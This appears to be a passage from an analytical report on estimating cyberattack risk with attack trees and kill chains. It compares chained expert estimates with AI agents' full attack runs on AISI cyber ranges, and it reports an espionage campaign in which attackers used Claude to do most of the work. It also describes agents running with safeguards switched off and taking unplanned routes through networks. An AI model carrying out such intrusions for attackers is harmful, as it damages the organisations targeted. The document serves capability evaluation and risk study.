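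Holm and Helgeson's *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* shows how much any such ranking may depend on the attacker. They ran four programs that imitate attackers for a total of 1,700 hours on a cyber range. On average, Lore compromised 97% of the machines, Caldera compromised 7%, and Infection Monkey compromised none. The study didn't test a model's forecasts, but a model that gave each machine a 50% chance of being compromised would have been far too low for Lore and far too high for the other two. The average rate across the three programs, about 35%, isn't close to the rate for any one of them.

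Few studies have tested whole models against attacks, and some newer work still compares one model with another. In *Vulnerability Metrics for Graph-based Configuration Security*, for example, Iganibo, Albanese and colleagues checked their measures against a different scoring system. Agreement between two scoring systems is reassuring only if one of them has been checked against attacks. AI agents now attack simulated networks in much larger numbers than human teams did, and their results provide separate evidence about chained estimates.

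### Thirty targets and a few successes

Few incident reports include a count of targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) includes one. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers succeeded in a "small number of cases".

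It is tempting to test a kill chain against these figures. Suppose the small number was three, so that 10% of the attacks succeeded, and take two models of the same three stages:

| | Foothold | Access to data | Copying | End-to-end success | Expected among 30 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 |

Both models predict the total exactly, but they differ at nearly every stage. In model A, attackers break into 24 of the 30 organisations but mostly fail to get the data out. In model B, they break into seven or eight, and most of those who reach the data copy it. Many other combinations of stage probabilities also multiply to 0.1, so errors at different stages can cancel out without changing the total.

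The difference matters when an organisation uses the models to choose a defence. Suppose a new monitoring system lowers the chance of copying the data to 0.2. The attackers' predicted success rate falls by one fifth to 0.08 in Model A, and by three quarters to 0.025 in Model B. The organisation could buy the system or reject it depending on which model it used, even though both would have passed the test.

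Counts for each stage would show which model fits better. If the report had given the number of organisations where the attackers gained a foothold, a figure near 24 would have supported model A, and a figure near 7 would have supported model B. An analyst would also need to know where each failed attempt stopped and why.

Even the total of three successes in thirty attempts is weak evidence. If the attempts were independent, that total would be compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 2% and 27%, and the thirty organisations can't all have been equally hard to attack. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it discovered them, so some attempts counted as failures may have been unfinished. The campaign is public because Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, detected it and chose to publish. Undetected campaigns may have very different success rates.

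### Why good tests are rare

Most of these difficulties would remain even if every company were eager to help. A company that discovers two successful intrusions in a year rarely knows how many attempts it faced. The attackers' success rate was 10% if there were 20 attempts and 0.1% if there were 2,000. The company's systems may record thousands of blocked connections, but it is hard to tell which were part of a serious attempt, or whether ten of them came from one attacker. The count of successes also leaves out intrusions that were never detected.

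Defences change as well, often because of the prediction. If a model estimates that attackers have a 60% chance of breaking into a server, and the company repairs the server before an attack that then fails, the prediction looks wrong although it may have prevented a theft. If the company repairs only the systems with the worst ratings, those systems may end up among the safest, and an analyst who later compares the ratings with the intrusions could then find that systems with better ratings were broken into more often.

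One remedy is to save each forecast with the state of the network at the time, and to attack an unrepaired copy of that network. A company with more weaknesses than it can repair in one month can instead choose at random which to repair first. Attacks on the rest then provide a fair comparison, but some of the worst weaknesses stay open a little longer. Few security managers would agree to that, so most experiments use simulated networks.

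Each network is also different, so an analyst who gives one bank a 20% chance of being breached can't check that forecast against hundreds of similar cases, as a weather forecaster can with days given a 20% chance of rain. Pooling forecasts for many companies partly solves this, because calibration requires only that the model's 20% forecasts come true 20% of the time, whichever companies they concern. An observed rate of 20% can reliably rule out a true rate of 10% only after about 100 such forecasts, assuming the attacks are independent. A single flaw in software that all the companies use would break this assumption, as the Windows flaw did in the Swedish test.

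An experimenter can repeat attacks on a simulated network by resetting it after each one, and can record the failures and count how many attackers reach each stage. But the attackers know that nobody will arrest them, they usually have a few days at most, and the experimenter has placed the targets where an attacker could find them. Predicting these attacks well is evidence for a model, but it doesn't show that the model can predict real attacks, which matters most to its users.

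### The claim that trees are only for comparing options

Supporters of attack trees often reply that a tree is meant to show which of several defences helps most, and that it can do this correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. They say nobody should take the root value literally.

The models might rank defences correctly even if their probabilities are poorly calibrated. This is a sensible position and would explain much of how people use the models. If every success probability in a kill chain is twice what it should be, the order of any two defences that each halve one stage is unaffected. But a ranking is still a claim about what attackers will do, and errors in the leaf probabilities aren't usually so uniform. Models A and B give the same total but differ on where a defence would help. Nicoletti and colleagues' ranking of two espionage campaigns reversed depending on how many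 techniques they assumed the attacker needed.

An analyst can start by varying the leaf values within the range that experts consider plausible, which takes little effort and needs no attackers. If the preferred defence changes, the tree doesn't support that choice. A tree that passes this test could still be wrong because it is missing a branch.

Testing whether a model ranks defences correctly would require pairs of networks that are identical except for the defence. The analyst would predict which network in each pair will resist attack better, and attackers who don't know the prediction would then attack both. Guessing would get all ten of ten pairs right only about once in a thousand tries, so ten correct predictions would be hard to attribute to luck. This test needs far fewer networks than a test of calibration.

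Running enough attacks on each network is a bigger expense. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time against one network and 10% against the other. After ten independent attacks on each, the weaker network will have suffered more successful attacks only 62% of the time, and fewer 16% of the time. After a hundred attacks on each, it will have suffered more about 97% of the time. Human teams can't run that many attacks at a reasonable price. Programs such as Lore can, but the result will then hold for attackers who behave like Lore.

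Attack trees should also be compared with simpler methods, such as repairing the most severe vulnerabilities first or asking an experienced administrator. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same budget and copies of the same network, let only one group use attack trees, and then have attackers try to break into both groups' networks. This would also test trees that are used mainly to organise a discussion, without calculating a root value. If the group using trees ended up with the safer networks, that would be good evidence that the trees are useful, even if their probabilities were badly calibrated.

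## Stage-by-stage risk models of AI-assisted attacks

Most tests of whether an AI model could help attackers measure one skill at a time. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a small system built for the purpose. The score doesn't show how much the model would raise the chance of completing a whole attack. If AI doubles the chance of getting through one stage from 0.05 to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the chance of completing the attack doubles too. But if attackers already got through that stage nine times in ten, even a perfect AI model would raise their overall chance by only a ninth. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to model the rest of the attack, so some of them use kill chains and MITRE ATT&CK.

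### Bottlenecks and costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind note that a company can't tell from a high score on a single-skill test which defences to buy. They propose to measure how much AI lowers the cost of each attack stage, because they think the main danger is that expensive stages become cheap. They want to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

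To choose attacks for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven archetypes: phishing, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, attacks on previously unknown flaws, and two common kinds of attack on websites. They divided each one into Lockheed Martin's seven stages. The records show what attackers wanted AI to do, which may not be where it helped them most. Murray and colleagues, who started from the same list for their own models, object that some entries aren't whole attacks, since phishing is usually only one step.

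A "bottleneck" is any stage that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. To find the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2017 WannaCry outbreak. They assumed a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI.

| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
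|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

The resources an attack takes are the sum of what its stages take. If AI eliminated the resources needed for weaponization, the average attack would take 36% fewer resources, and an attacker could launch about 1.6 times as many attacks with the same total. Doing the same for installation would save only 3%. But most attacks can still fail at a stage that takes few resources. If only one delivery in ten gets through, doubling that rate would double the number of successful attacks, even though delivery takes just 8% of the resources, because the stages' success probabilities multiply.

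An attacker who can keep trying cares about both the cost of an attempt and its probability of success. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds with probability 0.05, each success costs $200,000 on average. Halving the cost or doubling the probability reduces this to $100,000. The survey covers only cost, and its thirteen attacks were all famous and mostly successful, so it can't show where ordinary attacks fail.

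Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges that tested the bottleneck skills. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6%). They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. This result is now only of historical interest, because 2026 models can take over AISI's whole simulated company network.

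Estimating how much effort AI saves an attacker is harder, because the savings aren't proportional to the solve rate. Solving 40% of the evasion challenges may save most of the work if wrong answers are harmless and easy to spot, but it may save nothing if the attacker has to check every answer by hand. The framework calls for comparing how long AI and people take to do a task, which would help, but the Gemini results are solve rates.

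### Nine models of expected damage

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published a different kind of model in December 2025. They estimate the yearly damage from one type of attack:

```
yearly damage = number of attackers
                × attempts per attacker per year
                × probability that an attempt succeeds
                × damage per success
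```

AI can raise any of the four factors. The increase is called "uplift" and is calculated by comparing the damage with AI to the damage in a baseline where AI gives attackers no real help.

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. Combinations were left out if they were unrealistic, rare, too similar to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. The attackers' levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from 1 (an amateur) to 5 (a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states).

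| Attacker's level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, then invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized firms |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Small and medium-sized organisations with valuable data |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium-sized firms |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, telecoms and internet companies |
| 3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms |
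| 3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| 4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity company |
| 4 | Sabotage | A major electricity company |
| 5 | Espionage | An aerospace and weapons contractor |

They considered building an attack tree for each scenario but decided against it for three reasons. A tree describes one particular network, and AI may help more against some networks than others. Little data exists on particular networks. A full tree also needs more estimates than experts could supply, especially if the steps depend on one another.

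These are good reasons not to draw one company's network and treat it as typical, but the model they built instead is still an attack tree, though a shallow one. Its root is an AND node with a branch for each tactic the attack needs, out of the fourteen in ATT&CK at the time. They split a tactic into techniques only where this would help estimate AI's effect. They combine the techniques by an AND rule, by an OR rule for attackers who can try every technique, or by a CHOICE rule for attackers who can try only one. Separating OR from CHOICE is welcome, because in many attack trees it is unclear which of the two applies.

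In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain how finely they split an attack. Smaller steps are easier to picture and to match with a test of AI. But estimating the chance of success for each listed route leaves out routes that nobody has listed, which an expert could allow for when estimating a state's overall chance of getting into a network. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same small step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

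A specialist reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a single reviewer, and an original estimate that is wrong for plausible reasons would be harder to spot than a planted error.

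### From benchmark scores to probabilities

There are no records of how often attackers succeed with AI of a given ability. Murray and colleagues therefore start from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and ask experts what a given score would mean for an attack. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Murray and colleagues had an AI model rank these flaws by difficulty.

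They ask experts questions of this form: if this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve (more than nine times in ten), and a criminal group has full access to the model, how likely is the group to get through this stage? Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

Nine of the 43 specialists invited agreed to take part. Each answered alone, discussed the answers with the others in an online workshop, and then answered again. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each person (ten factors at five levels of ability), so the nine covered only ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the roles of five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. It also answered for the ransomware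 scenario so that the two sets of answers could be compared. One human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

A computer then combines the answers by random sampling. In each run it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies them. Taking all the values from one person is sensible because if an expert rates AI highly at every stage, the high values stay together, and the spread of the totals reflects the disagreement between experts.

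AI models are hard to place on the difficulty scale because they don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of in October 2025 was five solved tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of a model quite unlike the real one.

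### Ransomware against a smaller firm

The appendix details one baseline, in which about ten criminals rent ransomware from a larger gang. They break into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing system. Then they copy the firm's data, encrypt its files, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", the gangs' customers. They assume that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. Of those groups, they assume that 40% target firms of this size, that 40% of the groups targeting such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups meeting all these criteria break in through a software flaw. This gives about nine groups, which they round to ten, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. Multiplying the percentages assumes that these habits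 are independent.

The model assumes 200 attempts per group per year. This figure draws on three estimates: 150 based on the group's working capacity, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the group together. The second and third estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the 6.4% success rate that the model calculates, they would be about 550 and 625.

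The first column of the next table gives the most likely probability of each stage without AI. The other two columns give the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of October 2025 and for an AI model that can solve nearly everything in both benchmarks.

| Stage | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Top benchmark level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution (running the attackers' code) | 50% | 61% | 60% |
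| Privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights) | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery (finding the important systems) | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection (gathering the data) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Command and control | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Exfiltration (copying the data out) | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Reconnaissance and preparation have a probability of 100%, because an attack that fails there never starts and so doesn't count as an attempt. The first column multiplies to 0.064. The model leaves the victim's decision to pay out of this product and includes it in the damage, which is about $165,000 in ransom (30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average) plus $650,000 for recovery. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

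```
10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year
```

The estimate of yearly damage depends on attempts and success probability only through their product, which is about 13 successful attacks per group per year. Past cases offer a more direct estimate of that number. The appendix cites roughly three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate. Its estimate of 350 attempts treats an affiliate as one person, which implies about 35 successes a year for a group of ten. Elsewhere it defines an affiliate as the whole group, which implies three to six. The yearly damage could therefore be less than half the stated figure or nearly three times as much, whatever the stage probabilities are.

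The table also shows how small gains compound along a chain. With the AI of October 2025, no stage improves by more than about a fifth, but the gains at initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact multiply to a factor of about 1.6, or about 2.1 at the top benchmark level. Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates of the other four stages, whose baselines were already at least 85%. The changes in those rows probably come from fitting curves to the baseline ranges, not from AI.

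Random sampling gives much less precise estimates. For the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of the sampled totals run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, and the most common success probability is only about a seventh of the product of the most likely stage values. An increase of 60% or even 100% is small compared with this range, whose top is about 200 times its bottom.

### What the models found

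AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in the amateur phishing scenario, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalized messages. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The simulated experts argued that more attempts would also raise the risk of getting caught.

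In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI lowered the expected damage. One possible reason, given by the simulated experts, is that AI tools mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in how the estimates were made. The baseline ranges often had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ones.

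This can turn an increase into a decrease. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation samples from a distribution with a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If a baseline runs from 1 to 40 and the most likely value is 10, the mean is 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 11, but gives a range from 5 to 17. The mean is then 11, so the risk model shows AI reducing the number of attackers, although the expert expected an increase. When people wrote the baseline and an AI model wrote the estimates, any difference in how they express uncertainty looks like an effect of AI on crime.

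Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains to find which tactics gained most, since logarithms turn a product into a sum. By this method, execution accounts for 41% of the increase from the AI of October 2025, initial access for 20% and impact for 6%, based on the most likely values of the five re-estimated stages in the table. Across all the scenarios, execution, impact and initial access gained most according to the study's summary, while the detailed results also include lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varies a lot between scenarios, and initial access got harder in some. A tactic that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to gain, so the list partly reflects baseline success rates.

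### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware scenario is the only one where human and simulated experts can be compared. They agreed well on stage probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6% and none above 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

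Moderate disagreements can produce such a gap when they are multiplied together. If one group's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its total is an eighth as large, and if each is 70% lower, its total is less than a thirtieth as large. The human average also lay above the middle half of the human distribution because a minority of very high values pulled it up. For example, if eight experts expected damage to double and a ninth expected it to grow a hundredfold, the average would be nearly thirteenfold growth.

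It isn't clear which group is closer to the truth. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. But the simulated experts sometimes expected a more capable AI model to help less, as in the execution row of the table. They also agreed more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the same AI model played all five. The results for the other eight scenarios come from simulated experts alone, so even the finding of uplift in seven of nine is tentative. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

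The humans' discussion is in some ways more informative than their numbers. Several doubted that a lack of skill was what kept new groups out of ransomware, because the large gangs demand deposits and victims pay more readily when they know the gang's name. They also struggled to relate scores on security puzzles to negotiating a ransom. The model uses Cybench for that step, partly because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark fits it well.

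### Testing the assumptions

In the models, an attack fails unless every included tactic succeeds. This is too strict for ransomware, because a gang can demand money after only encrypting the files or only copying the data. With the baseline values, attackers have a 0.104 probability of completing the stages that theft and encryption share. If theft and encryption are independent after those stages, the probability of achieving at least one is 0.10, compared with 0.064 for both. The model therefore treats as failures more than a third of the attacks that would harm the firm, although those would usually do less damage.

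In the model, each stage also either succeeds or fails, so a thorough study of the victim and a careless one both count as successful reconnaissance, even though the thorough one makes later stages easier. Murray and colleagues reply that experts can allow for this by giving later stages higher probabilities. That is difficult because the experts must already combine every use of a tactic into one number, even if the attackers move between machines a dozen times.

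Google's specialists found that reconnaissance and weaponization were the most common bottlenecks. In the ransomware model, reconnaissance and resource development, the tactic that covers most of weaponization, already have a probability of 100%. If AI halved the resources attackers need for both, those probabilities couldn't rise. The savings would have to appear as more attempts, more attackers or better results later on. An analyst who looked only at the stage probabilities would conclude that AI made no difference in the two stages where it might save attackers the most.

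Under the third assumption, the experts condition each tactic only on the previous one, which is exact only under certain conditions. Murray and colleagues add that conditioning on the benchmark score helps capture the remaining dependence, because a more capable AI model makes several stages easier at once. This holds for dependence that comes from the AI model, but not for dependence that comes from differences between victims, because the benchmark score is the same whichever firm the criminals attack.

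For example, suppose initial access, execution and privilege escalation succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 at the weaker half of firms, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.45 at the stronger half. The averages match the baseline. Multiplying them gives 0.21, but attackers get through all three stages at 36% of firms. Estimating each stage's probability given success at the earlier stages avoids this error. Some of the appendix's reasoning does this, but much of it starts from surveys of small firms in general.

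The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't respond to AI. Both assumptions tend to make the estimated damage too high. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the probability that an attacker gets past an AI model's safeguards. This correction is easy in principle, but no one can estimate that probability.

### When the benchmark runs out

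The settings for "current" AI are out of date. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted in 2025. The top level in the risk models, where AI can solve all but the last few Cybench tasks, was hypothetical when the experts considered it. The strongest AI models of late 2026 have very probably come most of the way to it, so for the stages tied to Cybench, the last column of the table is likely to be a better guide to the present than the middle one. For BountyBench, the October 2025 setting was probably too low from the start, because the public results didn't yet include the newest AI models.

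The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues accepts only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, since a benchmark that every strong model completes doesn't distinguish between them. The experts' answers don't cover progress beyond the benchmark's top level, so an AI model that can barely solve the hardest task would get the same stage probabilities as one that can run a whole intrusion unaided.

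## Chained estimates compared with full attack runs by AI agents

Experts have to make several layers of judgements to turn a benchmark score into the probability that an attack succeeds. Evaluators can skip those judgements by giving an AI agent a goal on a cyber range, which is a simulated network, and measuring how often it reaches the goal. They can then compare this success rate with an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage.

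Comparing a chained estimate with full attack runs tests the estimate only if the stage probabilities come from another source, such as experts, past attacks or separate tests of each stage. Success rates counted in the same runs always multiply to the completion rate, because the number of runs that pass one stage is the denominator for the next and cancels out.

### The Last Ones

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to get from first reconnaissance to full takeover of The Last Ones, its 32-step company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for the newer version and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

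Other tables of these results differ slightly. Anterola and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10, a figure from OpenAI. They also pair the newer Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 with an average of 22 completed steps, but AISI reported that average for the earlier version, which finished 3 of 10.

Six successes in ten runs are compatible with any true success rate from about 0.26 to 0.88. A rate outside that range would produce a result this extreme less than one time in 40. Anterola and colleagues recommend reporting such ranges. They also propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once the lower end of its model's range is above zero, to keep a single lucky run from triggering the requirement. But by the method they use, one success in ten runs already puts the lower end at 0.003, which is enough to trigger it.

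The number of steps completed provides more data than the number of finished runs, but it is a poor substitute. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step had stopped the same share of the runs that reached it, those seven would have averaged only about 12, so the hardest steps probably come late. Anthropic's older model Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. If the steps were equally hard, it would have finished about 22% of its runs, but it finished none of its ten.

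### A product of 0.084

Anterola and colleagues also give a chained estimate for attacks by organised criminals. They borrow the stage values from the SaferAI model of ransomware against smaller firms, which multiply to 0.084. The same paper gives Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones as 0.60, about seven times as high.

They call 0.084 a placeholder, not a forecast for the range, because lateral movement and copying the data out are the stages that limit AI models most on The Last Ones, whereas in the ransomware model AI helps most with initial access and execution. Raising the probability of lateral movement from 0.50 to 0.80 and of copying from 0.70 to 0.95 raises the product from about 0.05 to 0.12. They use the range results for their damage estimates instead. Estimated damage is proportional to the success rate, so for this type of attacker the choice between the two numbers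 changes the damage estimate about sevenfold.

Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. If the true success rate on the range were 0.084, six or more successes in ten runs would happen about once in 18,000 sets of runs, and at 0.12 about once in 2,500. But the earlier version's three successes are compatible with true rates from 0.07 to 0.65, which include 0.084. A clear conflict appeared only with a newer version of the same model, so an analyst who made the comparison in April 2026 would not have found one.

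#### A stronger model with a head start

The borrowed values are for a different attack and a different attacker. Criminals first have to break into the firm and finally encrypt its files. On The Last Ones, the AI agent starts with access to the network and finishes by taking control. Mythos Preview is also more capable than the AI that existed when the ransomware model was published.

The ransomware model's own numbers give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. It includes simulated experts' estimates for an AI model that can solve nearly everything in the two benchmarks, and an analyst can start from those and remove the stages that the range leaves out:

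| | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues' product | 0.084 |
| Stage values for AI at the top of both benchmarks | 0.14 |
| The same, with access to the network already granted | 0.18 |
| The same, without encrypting the files | 0.22 |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 0.60 (0.26 to 0.88) |

These changes raise the estimate to 0.22, just below the lower end of the range for the observed rate. Most of the gap to 0.60 is still unexplained.

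#### No defenders

The absence of defenders could account for the rest. AISI says that its range lacks active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The ransomware values are for real firms, which have at least some defences. If defenders stopped one attack in seven at each of the seven stages left in the last version of the chain, a success rate of 0.60 would fall to about 0.20.

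Each run on The Last Ones had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Because nobody was looking for the attacker, an agent that failed at one step could use more tokens to try another approach. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The 0.60 success rate is therefore specific to this model and this budget, and a larger budget would probably have raised it.

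*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* adds that the evaluators told the models whether they had completed the task. This feedback probably matters less here than on a test with written answers, because an attacker can usually tell whether it controls a network.

#### Correlated stages

If the experts overlooked how much firms differ in their defences, this common cause makes 0.084 too low even for ransomware.

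The ten runs on The Last Ones all took place on the same network, so differences between firms can't have affected them. But AISI built that network to be small and weakly defended, and planted a route through it. If one firm in ten is as easy to attack as The Last Ones, with a success rate of 0.60, and the rate at the other nine is 0.027, the average across firms is 0.084. A rate of 0.60 on The Last Ones is therefore compatible with a much lower average across firms.

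The gap is therefore good evidence against reusing stage probabilities from one kind of attack for another, but weak evidence against multiplying them. A much better test of multiplying would be to ask experts for the stage probabilities of The Last Ones before a new model attempts it, then compare their product with the completion rate.

### When separate tests look too good

Chained estimates can also be too high. AISI has a set of narrower cyber tasks, each testing a skill such as taking apart an unfamiliar program. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed a token limit.

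The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours, about as long as two of these tasks. Multiplying success rates of 100% would predict that both models always finish it, but one finished 6 runs in ten and the other finished 3. Six tasks are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that hours of expert work measure difficulty equally well in both settings. A more important difference is that a narrow task is self-contained, while on the range an agent has to work out which machine to attack next and use something it found hours earlier.

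The ransomware values would have led an analyst to underestimate Mythos Preview on this range, and the narrow tasks would have led to an overestimate. Correcting every chained estimate in the same direction would therefore be a mistake.

### Zero Energy

In all these comparisons, the attack follows a route that somebody planted or wrote down. AISI's newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route and imitates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

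AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while a third never did. The run counts and medians appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
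| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five-hour figure in the headline is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

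A misconfiguration by the builders also gave the models access to more internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.

The results therefore estimate a conditional probability, the chance of taking over the network given a foothold. By the same standard as before, twelve successes in twelve runs imply that this chance is at least 0.74 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The runs provide almost no evidence about the chance of getting in from outside. If an outsider gained such a foothold one time in ten, the chance of end-to-end success would be about 0.1, even if every later step were certain to succeed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

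For someone using the public version, the estimate must also be multiplied by the chance of getting past the safeguards. Money would hardly limit an attacker with the unrestricted model, since a hundred attempts at $168 each would cost less than $17,000. Over that many attempts, even a small chance of success per attempt could become a much larger chance of succeeding at least once.

#### What unforeseen routes do to an estimate

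The people who designed and reviewed Zero Energy knew the network better than most people who draw attack trees know theirs, and they had every reason to close any easy route they noticed. If they had drawn a tree of the finished network, every route in it would probably have looked difficult, and multiplying the step probabilities along the most promising one would have given a low number. The two Astra models still got through every time. AI agents found routes that the builders had not intended, so the risk of a branch missing from the tree, usually a theoretical worry, was real here.

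The misconfiguration is a second example. Experts had reviewed the design, but the network AISI built differed from it. A tree based on the design would have given the wrong starting point for an attacker, even if it listed every route.

If an agent can also use unlisted paths, the product of the probabilities along one listed path is only a lower bound on its chance of success. For example, ten unlisted paths that each work with probability 0.05 would raise that chance from 0.084 to 0.45, if the paths are independent and the agent has time to try them all.

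Lists of known techniques may also become less complete as agents improve. An analyst who fills in a tree from MITRE ATT&CK starts with techniques that past attackers have used, but an agent that invents methods may use others. AISI describes both Astra models as doing "original and experimental security research" on the range. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

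### From no successes to all of them

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, to 100% with GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November. There were no results from a model in between to show a trend.

An analyst can extrapolate very little from zero successes. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve runs, its true success rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 26%. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A model that runs out of tokens just before the end gets the same score as one that never gets started.

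Long chains make sudden jumps in the completion rate more likely. An improvement that looks modest in single-step tests, from 90% to 99% success, raises the completion rate for a chain of 32 such steps from 3% to 72%.

Separate tests of two of these models show something similar. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares their scores on challenges that each test a single skill:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
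|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

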